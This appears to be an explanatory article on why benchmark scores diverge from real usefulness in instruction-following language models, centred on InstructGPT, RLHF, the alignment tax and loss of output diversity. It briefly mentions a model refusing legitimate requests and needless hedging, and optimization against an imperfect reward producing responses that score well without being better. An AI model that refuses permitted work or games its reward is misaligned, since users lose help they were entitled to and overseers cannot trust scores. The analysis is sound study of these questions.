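# Benchmark scores and real-world usefulness in instruction-following language models

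## What is the difference between a benchmark score and usefulness?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, and developers use the result, usually a single number, to compare language models. Usefulness is how much a model helps its users achieve what they want in the setting where they use it. The two often rise together, since a model that cannot add will do badly on an arithmetic test and be less useful to an accountant. But benchmarks can miss qualities that matter to users. In August 2022, the AI company OpenAI reported that some customers found InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, much less creative than the models OpenAI had started from, and public benchmarks had not shown this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general pattern that results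 on tests before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in real settings.

### From predicting text to following instructions

Every such model begins as a base model, a network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). A base model learns a great deal this way, but it continues a question or instruction instead of responding to it as a person would. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, gives examples from its base model, GPT-3. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. Given a piece of code and a question about the purpose of a list in it, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and no answer. Both are reasonable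 guesses at what comes next on a web page. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows a recent small base model also treating an instruction as text to complete.

An instruction-following model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow requests. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ouyang and colleagues carried out in three steps.

They began with demonstrations. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good responses to requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 requests in all. Next came comparisons. A contractor saw between four and nine responses to the same request and ranked them, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict such rankings. The reward model assigns a number r(x, y) to a response y to a request x, and training adjusts these numbers until the difference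 between any two of them gives the odds that a person will prefer one response to the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

The last step was reinforcement learning. The language model responded to about 31,000 requests without human labels, the reward model scored the responses, and the PPO algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores. A penalty kept the model close to the version that had learned from demonstrations, because optimizing too hard for an imperfect reward produces responses that score well but are no better. Training therefore uses a stand-in for usefulness before anyone runs a benchmark. The model learns to satisfy a prediction of what 40 contractors would prefer, and those contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

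Developers have since varied every part of the three-step recipe. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how the field grew from that recipe into a wider set of techniques called post-training. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons. *What Broke & Why* (2026) adds a later stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the outcome, such as whether the answer to a sum matches or code passes its tests. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, the "human feedback" in RLHF comes from a ready-made reward model, with no new human judgments. That recipe uses RLHF only for open-ended quality, which a program can't check.

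### What benchmarks measure

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches the key exactly. Nobody can observe mathematical reasoning directly, so the word problems stand in for it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) counts a public leaderboard as a further component, and much of a benchmark's influence comes from its leaderboard. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with the capabilities they stand in for.

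Most benchmarks consist of questions that a program can mark. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of the score. Such tests are cheap to run and repeatable. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends them in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, particularly to organisations short of time or expertise, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective.

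Some requests, such as writing a wedding toast, have no answer key, so testers use preference comparisons. A person, or another language model acting as an AI judge, sees two responses and picks the better one. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. A preference leaderboard is a public ranking that is built from many such votes on anonymous pairs. An AI judge can also grade a single response against a rubric, which is a written set of criteria. AI judges appeared in 17.1% of the reviewed benchmarks and human ratings in 13.0%.

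Multi-step tasks are closer to real work. The model runs as an agent, which means it repeatedly chooses an action and carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a code executor. The score depends on the result, for example whether a repaired program now passes its tests. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks, but the review only covers conference papers up to 2024, and tests of agents have multiplied since.

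### Two formulas and three sources of the gap

Let x stand for a kind of request. A test contains each kind in some proportion p_test(x), its task mix, and the model earns an average mark s(x) on that kind. The benchmark score is

S = Σ p_test(x)·s(x)

Real use has a task mix of its own, p_use(x), and each kind of response has some value to the user, v(x). Usefulness is

U = Σ p_use(x)·v(x)

Comparing the two as functions goes back to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), who borrowed the idea from microeconomics in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*. They compared the benefit a practitioner gets from a model with the "benefit" implied by a leaderboard's ranking, and asked where the two functions differ. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) define utility more strictly, as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal because of the AI system. This definition subtracts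 what the person could have done without the system, so a flawless translation has little utility for someone who already knows both languages.

A benchmark holds a limited number of questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on those questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in accuracy on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population. Adding questions reduces this uncertainty, but the score still doesn't measure usefulness, because the wider population also consists of test questions.

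To see what does separate S from U, put marks and values on the same scale of 0 to 100, and let s′(x) be the mark that the test's own rule would give to the responses the model produces in real conditions. Then

U − S = Σ [p_use(x) − p_test(x)]·s(x) + Σ p_use(x)·[s′(x) − s(x)] + Σ p_use(x)·[v(x) − s′(x)]

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation always holds. The first sum is the effect of different tasks, the next the effect of different conditions of use, and the last the effect of different scoring. (The split is bookkeeping. Taking the steps in another order would assign somewhat different amounts to each cause, with the same total.)

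In a hypothetical example, a test is 80% factual questions and 20% writing, while real use is 30% factual questions and 70% writing. Each answer's mark exactly matches its value to the user, and conditions are the same in the test and in real use, so any difference between the score and usefulness comes from the mix of tasks.

| | Questions | Writing | Test score (80/20) | Usefulness (30/70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
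| Model A | 90 | 50 | 82 | 62 |
| Model B | 80 | 70 | 78 | 73 |

On the test, A earns 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 and B earns 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 = 78. In use, A earns 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62 and B earns 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 70 = 73. A scores four points higher than B on the test but eleven points lower in use, even though every individual mark is accurate. B comes out ahead whenever writing makes up more than a third of requests. If A were better than B at both questions and writing, it would lead under any mix of the two, so task mix alone can reverse the order only when the models have different strengths.

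Changing the weights can also change the ranking of real systems. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) compares methods for finding the right stored skill for an AI agent, on a test where one type of query supplies 774 of the 1,235 items. One method led when the researchers gave that type no weight, and another led when they gave it half the weight or more, although every method's output stayed the same. For language models, Ouyang and colleagues found that open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of their customers' requests, while classification and question answering, which public datasets favour, made up only about 18%. That is more uneven than the invented 30/70 split.

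A mismatch in scoring can be harder to spot, because the test may contain the right tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which an AI agent wrote code that worked but still needed significant human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before it could be used in a real project. That code would get full marks on a test that checks only whether it runs. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that leaderboards also leave out a model's size, its energy use and how long it takes to reply. Someone building a multiplayer game may get no value from an excellent response that arrives ten seconds late. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, traces the problem to the decision to automate marking, which puts evaluators under pressure to measure whatever a machine can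 mark. The network joins nine countries and the European Union.

Conditions of use cover everything around the request, including the user's language, repeated use and the person working with the model. The same guidance advises evaluators to match the prompt format, style of interaction and task complexity of the intended application as far as is practical. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) notes that standard tests of tool use mostly assume users who write in English. When users write in Chinese, Hindi or Igbo, a model may put values in that language into a software command that accepts only English ones, and error rates rise significantly. A benchmark average can also hide inconsistent results on the same task. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment by Princeton researchers based on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models, argues for measuring reliability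 separately from accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that a model's accuracy when working alone does not reliably predict how well a person and the model do together.

### Three complaints that sound alike

"The model is no good at this" can mean that the model cannot do the task, for example because it never learned the necessary facts. Rewording the question will not supply them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture.

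It can also mean that the model is able to do what the user or developer intends but does something else, which is called misalignment. GPT-3's multiple-choice options are an example, since GPT-3 did answer that question about the code roughly half the time on repeated attempts. When researchers asked InstructGPT what happens if one fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved before mentioning the pumpkin breaking. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this came from their own instructions, which had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters.

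A practical way to tell inability from misalignment is to try again with a better prompt or several attempts. Evaluators do this, calling it capability elicitation, when they want to know the most a model can do. The resulting score is weak evidence about misalignment because the evaluators have worked around it. A user who types one plain sentence gets s′ and may never see s.

A model may also do exactly what the user asked and still produce a result with no value. For example, a student may ask for a finished programming exercise, receive a correct one, and be no better at programming the following week. Among the 28 deployment cases they examined, Mondal and Bhardwaj found that educational systems that helped students complete tasks frequently failed to improve what the students retained or could apply elsewhere. A more capable or more obedient model would not fix this, because the student's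 request differed from the student's goal. A benchmark that grades the finished exercise measures only whether the model fulfilled the request.

### Whose usefulness?

So far "the user" has been one person, but often there are at least two. Companies buy access to models to build products, so one firm may run a customer-service chatbot on another firm's model. The firm running the chatbot is the model developer's customer, the people who type into it are the end users, and v(x) can differ between them. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a model that maximises the time people spend on its platform, which those people may not want.

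Usefulness can also differ between groups within a single organisation. Mondal and Bhardwaj imagine a company deciding whether to give a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers, based on an 89% benchmark score and a vendor's figure of 32% faster work. They identify five groups with different goals: senior engineers, junior engineers, security engineers, managers, and the people who will eventually use the software. A junior engineer may finish faster but learn less, and the security team may have to deal with the problems that result. Averaging over all five groups would give a single value of U that might not describe any of them. OpenAI's 2022 report about creativity came from customers, so it is direct evidence of what those customers valued, but only second-hand evidence about the people using the products they built.

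## What did InstructGPT's tests show, and what did its customers report?

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, which let customers' software send text to the model and receive text back. It added a first instruction-following version as a beta early in 2021 and made the InstructGPT models the default on 27 January 2022. OpenAI described this in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) as the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. Kahn (2022) reported in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* that customers could still choose the original GPT-3. They could therefore compare it with the new default.

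### The training data and the two kinds of test

Ouyang and colleagues' roughly 40 contractors, whom they call labelers, wrote about 11,300 of the roughly 13,000 requests that came with demonstrations. Only 1,430 came from customers, because OpenAI needed requests phrased as instructions and people rarely sent those to GPT-3. Customers supplied about 26,600 of the 33,000 requests used for comparisons and all 31,000 used for reinforcement learning.

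All the customer requests came from the Playground, a web page where people try out the models by hand. The researchers used none from customers' finished products because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground. The tasks in the paper therefore reflect people experimenting with a model, and may differ from the requests that a working advertising tool, for example, would send.

The researchers tested the models in two ways. First, labelers judged responses to about 3,200 requests, fewer than two per customer on average, from customers who had contributed no training data. They ranked the responses, graded each from 1 to 7 and filled in a checklist of more specific properties. Second, the researchers used standard academic datasets, all public, for tasks such as reading comprehension and translation, which a program can score.

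OpenAI's labelers judged the finished model by somewhat different criteria from those they had used to produce its training data. During training, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, it told them that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more.

### What the labelers preferred

InstructGPT came in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Labelers preferred the largest one's response to that of the equally large GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, give or take 3 points. That figure slightly overstates InstructGPT's advantage, because GPT-3 received the requests alone. A user who knew GPT-3 well would put a few worked examples before a request to show the model that it should follow instructions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best such prefix. When GPT-3 received the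 best one they found, labelers preferred InstructGPT in 71% of comparisons, give or take 4 points.

Training also mattered more than size. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger, even when GPT-3 had the prefix. They also judged that InstructGPT obeyed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did. On closed-domain tasks such as summarization, where the response should use only information from the supplied text, the InstructGPT models made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

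The tests could have favored InstructGPT, because the people judging it had also produced its training data, and the requests came from users of its earlier versions. Ouyang and colleagues checked for both problems. They hired a second group of labelers who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. They also ran the comparison on requests that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly. In a further check, they trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the labelers and used them to predict the choices of the rest. The predictions were 69.6% accurate, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices were used in training.

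The labelers were still not customers. They had to guess what a stranger wanted from the text of the request, and they could not see where the response would be used. InstructGPT was also not preferred in 29% of comparisons, so a minority of customers could easily have been dissatisfied.

### What the public datasets registered

RLHF made the model perform worse on several public datasets. Developers use the term "alignment tax" for this and any other loss that results from making a model behave as intended. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models with no worked examples in the prompt and with several. SQuAD 2.0 and DROP are reading-comprehension tests, and many DROP questions also require counting or comparing numbers. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage. F1 and BLEU measure how much the words of a response overlap with those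 of a reference answer.

| Test | Examples in prompt | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | none | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| | several | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | none | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| | several | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | none | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| | several | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | none | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
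| | several | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The last column is the repaired version, which the paper calls InstructGPT. The repair consists of continuing to train the model on ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data while reinforcement learning is going on. In full, training maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β·log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ·E[ log π(z) ]

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the version that has learned only from demonstrations, and z is a passage of pretraining text. The first part is the reward minus the penalty for drifting from π₀. The second part is the original objective of predicting text, and γ sets its weight (27.8 in the final models, with β at 0.02). The researchers also tried a simpler fix on the smallest model, raising β to hold it closer to where it started. In this test they measured drift from GPT-3 itself. Even a β of 2 did not restore the SQuAD and DROP scores,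 and it significantly reduced the reward.

Mixing in pretraining text raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's and recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and translation. The exception was DROP without examples, where the model lost more than 14 points and regained only about two. Reinforcement learning can't explain all of that loss, because the model trained only on demonstrations scored just 15.8. Part of the loss may come from how the model phrases its answers. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". A full-sentence reply can be just as correct, but every extra word lowers its F1 score, which falls below half if the reply repeats the question. Worked examples show the model that a short phrase is enough, and with them the model trained with pretraining text mixed in scores only two points below GPT-3. The paper does not test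 this explanation.

The safety datasets were also hard to score. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With the standard prompt, an automatic grader rated 69% of the large InstructGPT's answers as both true and informative, against 25% for GPT-3. Human graders found a significant but small improvement, and Ouyang and colleagues thank two of the benchmark's creators for pointing out that the automatic metrics overstated the gains. When people rated responses for toxicity, they found the model trained only on demonstrations the least toxic, but they also liked it least and rated its responses as fitting the prompt worst. The researchers suspected that it was producing very short or degenerate responses, which can easily avoid offensive content.

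### Could public datasets have replaced customers' requests?

OpenAI could have trained GPT-3 to follow instructions without customer data. FLAN and T0 are large collections of public datasets with a written instruction added to each task. Ouyang and colleagues trained one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on each collection, using about a million examples per copy. They kept the version of each that their reward model scored highest. If anything, this helped the FLAN and T0 models, since the reward model predicts what labelers like.

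The FLAN and T0 models both did better than plain GPT-3 on customers' requests, and about as well as GPT-3 with the prefix. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time (each ±4 points). But InstructGPT differed from them in two ways, because it was trained on different tasks and had also gone through reinforcement learning. The model trained only on demonstrations allows a cleaner comparison, since it learned by imitation, as the FLAN and T0 models did. Against that model, FLAN won about 30% of comparisons and T0 about 27%. So training on about 13,000 demonstrations, most of them on requests that labelers had invented, worked better than training on a million examples from public datasets. More of the same public data would probably not have helped, since the FLAN model's reward had levelled off after about 400,000 examples.

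The researchers offer two reasons. The first is the mismatch in tasks described earlier. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' requests, and generation alone made up 45.6%. The second is that public datasets contain a narrower range of inputs than real users come up with.

The 57% includes more than creative writing, though. The paper's examples of generation include a short story about a bear at the beach and rap lyrics based on a news article, but also a reply to a message, written from a list of bullet points. Someone who wants that reply may be happy to get much the same one every time. Still, generation and brainstorming are where a loss of creativity would hurt, and they made up most of the traffic.

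### What customers reported

On 24 August 2022, nearly seven months after InstructGPT's launch, OpenAI published *Our approach to alignment research*, by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. It is mainly about how to align much more capable future systems, but one paragraph lists InstructGPT's remaining faults. The model sometimes failed to follow simple instructions, was not always truthful, did not reliably refuse harmful tasks and sometimes gave biased or toxic responses. The InstructGPT paper had already reported faults of these kinds. The new item was that some customers found the responses "significantly less creative" than those of the base models, which OpenAI "hadn't realized from running InstructGPT on publicly available benchmarks".

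The same post states that customers on average preferred InstructGPT to the base models, and it describes the API as a source of feedback on how well alignment methods work in practice. Some users could still be worse off despite that average. A novelist looking for strange ideas might lose something useful with InstructGPT, even if a company that drafts polite emails is right to prefer it.

The public tests had missed a loss that bothered some customers, but in January they had shown losses that didn't put most customers off. Leike, one of the two leaders of the InstructGPT team, told Kahn that the reviewers and beta customers much preferred the new model's responses even though it did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some academic benchmarks.

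A thread on OpenAI's developer forum titled *The new "instruct" Davinci text models are boring and repetitive* may show what such customers meant. Davinci was the API's name for the largest GPT-3. The user who started the thread granted that the new models followed instructions, but found them much less creative, with short, repetitive outputs and far less variety. Another user had valued the original model for creative writing because regenerating produced a completely different text, whereas the new models gave nearly the same one each time. A third asked for a phone recommendation and was told that no single phone was best.

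These are separate faults. A user can see right away that an answer is short or bland, but has to ask more than once to notice a lack of output diversity, where the model gives the same text every time. The phone answer looks like the hedging that Ouyang and colleagues found in their own model and tentatively attributed to their instructions to labelers. The training data may also partly explain the short answers, since the median demonstration was only 18 tokens long for requests that labelers wrote themselves and 39 for customers' requests.

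Not everyone in the thread agreed. One participant ran a poetry generator on text-davinci-002, one of the new models, and found it surprisingly accurate. Contrary to the general complaint, the same person also found davinci-instruct-beta, an earlier instruction-following model, more creative than plain davinci. Another thought it all depended on the prompt. The thread has only a handful of posts, written by people with a reason to write, so it illustrates the complaint but doesn't show how common it was. None of the posts included outputs for others to judge.

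### Why neither track had caught it

OpenAI blamed only the public benchmarks, and their design explains why they missed the problem. Most of the tasks had one correct answer or a fixed set of options. When a task required the model to write something, the researchers cut off the response at the first line break and set the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At 0 the model always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt always gives the same response. These tests could not show whether a model had become repetitive across attempts, which the forum user checked by repeatedly pressing the regenerate button.

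The labelers' track is more puzzling, because its task mix was close to real use and nearly half of it was generation. The list of properties that labelers recorded for each response helps to explain the silence. Besides the grade for overall quality, it had eleven yes-or-no items:

- whether the response failed to follow the correct instruction
- whether it was inappropriate for a customer assistant
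- whether it made things up
- whether it satisfied a constraint in the instruction
- whether it contained sexual content
- whether it contained violent content
- whether it encouraged, or failed to discourage, violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm
- whether it denigrated a protected class
- whether it gave harmful advice
- whether it expressed an opinion
- whether it expressed a moral judgment

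Originality and variety are not among them, and they don't appear in the part of the labelers' instructions that Ouyang and colleagues print. That part explains helpfulness in terms of writing clearly, answering the question the user meant to ask, and not rambling. For borderline cases, the instructions told labelers to think about which response they would rather get from a customer assistant. That is an odd way to judge a story about a wise frog, though it makes sense for a refund request.

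A labeler could still have given a dull story a low grade for overall quality, or ranked it below a livelier one, so the evaluation could have measured creativity to some extent. But that grade would have been averaged with grades lowered for other faults, and the average would not have shown which were due to dullness. Sameness is even harder to measure this way because each grade belongs to a single response. A good story earns the same grade even if the model would write it again for the next ten people who ask.

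The first problem with the public datasets was that their mix of tasks didn't match real use. The labelers' evaluation covered roughly the right tasks, but its scoring rule left out something that some users valued.

### Leike's account of the alignment tax

Leike returned to the subject in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post about three kinds of tax that people tend to confuse. A performance tax is a drop in the model's capabilities compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release.

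InstructGPT's development cost and development time were both moderate. Training the large model with RLHF took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute and the demonstration stage took 4.9, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Leike roughly guesses that the whole development cost, including staff and labelers, was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's. The work took about nine months the first time, but by the time of the post OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three.

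Developers had usually measured the performance tax as points lost on standard benchmarks. Leike proposes measuring it instead as the extra computation the aligned model needs in use to get back to the old level of performance. If the model must always generate two responses and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four on a tenth of tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%. (Counting only the three additional responses would make it 30%.) A company can see directly from such a figure what its customers will pay. Leike thinks even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because API customers can so easily switch to a rival.

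The post then discusses what Leike calls usability, which standard benchmarks measure poorly. Base models are hard to use because they are not trained to help. Leike argues that the alignment tax on usability was strongly negative for most uses, meaning that alignment made the model better. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, and Leike thinks they probably would have even if OpenAI had spent a lot of extra computation on the base models' responses.

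The argument is plausible, and the labelers' preference for the 1.3-billion-parameter model supports it, but it has a limit that Leike partly acknowledges. The preference figures leave out content restrictions, so they miss the burden on users whose legitimate requests the model refuses. The same reasoning applies to creativity, since a tax that is negative for most uses can be positive for a few. The computing measure does not fit that case very well, because generating four responses and keeping the best helps when quality varies between attempts but does little for a writer who gets four nearly identical stories.

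### Which model were the customers using?

OpenAI's remark is a single sentence. It gives no examples, number of complaints or share of customers, and the post describes no test of whether the customers were right. The remark is good evidence that customers told OpenAI about a fault that its benchmarks had not revealed, since a company has little reason to invent that, but it is weak evidence about how large the fault was or even what exactly it was.

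The models that customers used were also not the ones in the paper. In a footnote to its January announcement, OpenAI explained that it had trained the deployed versions on the same human feedback data, but with a "similar but slightly different" method that it would describe later. The details appeared in OpenAI's model index, which *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces. According to the index, text-davinci-002 learned by imitating demonstrations written by people and model responses that labelers had rated 7 out of 7, a method OpenAI called FeedME. Reinforcement learning with a reward model came only with the model's successor, text-davinci-003.

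So the model that the forum users were discussing had not gone through RLHF, although many people at the time assumed it had. The August post added to the confusion by naming RLHF as OpenAI's main technique for aligning its deployed models. The complaints were therefore about a different set of models from the one that earned the 85% and 71% preferences in the paper. Reinforcement learning may still have influenced text-davinci-002 indirectly. If some of the top-rated responses came from earlier RLHF models, text-davinci-002 could have picked up those models' habits by copying them.

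The base models also differed. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* that text-davinci-001 descends from the original davinci, but text-davinci-002 descends from code-davinci-002, a later model whose training data included billions of lines of program code. A user who switched from davinci to text-davinci-002 and found it duller was therefore comparing models that differed in both base model and instruction tuning.

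Ye and colleagues compared six of these models on 21 public datasets, which gives a fairer measure of the alignment tax in a model that customers could use. Compared with its base model, text-davinci-002 did better on two of nine kinds of task and about the same or worse on the others, particularly when the prompt contained examples. In judging the sentiment of laptop reviews with three examples in the prompt, the base model was right 94 to 97% of the time and text-davinci-002 about 85%. The researchers tested the base model on only 100 items per dataset, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Adding RLHF, in text-davinci-003, changed results little on most tasks. The alignment tax on public tests thus appeared with imitation alone, much as scores on DROP had collapsed after the demonstration stage in the original paper.

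Those datasets test language understanding, so they cannot show whether the complaint about creativity is correct. To test that, researchers need to compare several responses to each request, using models that share a base and differ only in how developers trained them to follow instructions.

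## Does training to follow instructions make models less creative?

Training a model to follow instructions usually makes its responses to the same request more alike, and often makes each response better. Whether this makes the model less creative depends on whether "creative" refers to quality, originality or output diversity. Quality is how good a piece is when read on its own. Originality is how far it departs from what other writers or models would have produced, so judging it takes some knowledge of what else exists. Output diversity is how much a model's responses differ when it gets the same request repeatedly.

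A model's writing can be strong in quality, originality or diversity without being strong in all three. A model that returned the same excellent, original story every time would have no diversity, while random strings of words would be diverse but not worth reading. The customers who found InstructGPT less creative could have meant any of the three.

### Why marking single responses cannot reward variety

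Suppose a test gives each response y a mark s(y), and the model produces y with probability π(y). The model's average mark is

Σ π(y)·s(y)

This weighted average is highest when the model always gives its best-marked response. If two story openings would get marks of 9 and 8, a model that always writes the first averages 9, while one that alternates between them averages 8.5. If both would get 9, any mix averages 9, so the test gives developers no reason to keep both.

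To reward variety, a tester has to score several responses together. More accurate judges would not help, because the argument already assumes that every score is accurate. Asking judges to score originality would not help either, because the model would do best by repeating its most original story, which would no longer be original by the time a second reader received it.

### What RLHF aims for

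The reward model in RLHF also scores one response at a time, so reward alone would push the model towards a single response. The penalty for drifting from the starting model works against this. For a single request, and without the pretraining term that InstructGPT added, training maximises

E[ r(y) ] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y)·log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the one that training starts from. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. β sets the price of moving. The best possible solution is

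π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, substitute π* into the objective, which then becomes β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its highest, zero, when π equals π*.

So training multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Two responses with equal rewards keep their old odds, which means the penalty fully protects variety among responses that raters like equally. It gives much less protection when rewards differ slightly. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a response's odds by e⁵, or about 148, although an advantage of that size corresponds to winning only 52.5% of comparisons. (An actual training run may stop well short of the optimum.)

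### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters have a systematic preference for typical text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do this too, the reward contains an extra term:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α·log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is how well the response does the task, log π_ref(y) measures how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

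π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β)·exp( r_true(y)/β )

If four story openings are equally good, r_true is the same for all of them and drops out. If α is 2β, the remaining reward is 2β·log π_ref(y) and the exponent is 3. Training then cubes each opening's probability and rescales the four probabilities to add up to 100%.

| Opening | Reference model | Cubed | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lighthouse keeper finds a letter | 40% | 0.064 | 64% |
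| A stranger comes to town | 30% | 0.027 | 27% |
| A clock starts running backwards | 20% | 0.008 | 8% |
| An onion sues a chef | 10% | 0.001 | 1% |

The chance that two draws give the same opening, which is the sum of the squared probabilities, rises from 30% to about 49%. The onion story goes from one response in ten to one in a hundred, although no rater thinks it is worse. Doubling β would square the probabilities instead of cubing them, and the chance of a match would be about 39%.

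To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

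This is decent evidence that the bias exists, though typical text may also be clearer, and clarity is a good reason to call a response helpful. The estimates also can't be substituted directly into the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response and the β of a particular training run.

Another problem is that people's tastes differ, but a reward model gives each response one score for everybody. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgments of responses to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models and AI judges matched the human ratings less well where people's preferences differed, even when the responses were of similar overall quality.

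### Which stage of training narrows the output?

Researchers often call a strong loss of diversity "mode collapse", after the mode, the most probable value of a distribution. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* gives the example of models that refuse to write unrhymed poetry.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled test in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts. They trained one version only to imitate written summaries and another with RLHF as well, then drew 16 outputs from each version for each of 500 inputs. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning, although a measure of how often they contradicted each other showed no real difference. The RLHF model's summaries were also better, with GPT-4 as the judge, even for news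 articles, which it had not been trained on. Initial tests on general instructions showed no meaningful difference in diversity, but Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures, designed for short texts, didn't work well on longer responses.

They also tried raising β. According to the formula, this should pull the model back towards its more varied starting point, but the summaries became worse and less varied. The formula describes the best solution to the training problem, which a real run may not reach.

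Later work attributes much of the loss of diversity to training on demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from successive versions of Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, on a scale where 100% means maximum diversity. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after training on demonstrations and 10.8% after direct preference optimization. Bias in preference ratings could explain the second drop, but the first, larger drop happened before the model had learned from any comparisons.

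The content of the demonstrations matters too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released the intermediate versions. Its Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by just two other models. Its Instruct version started from Think as it was after the demonstration stage, then trained on examples from a wider range of sources. Its RL-Zero version went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity of meaning each stage removed or restored, averaged over 15 tasks.

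| Version | Demonstrations | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
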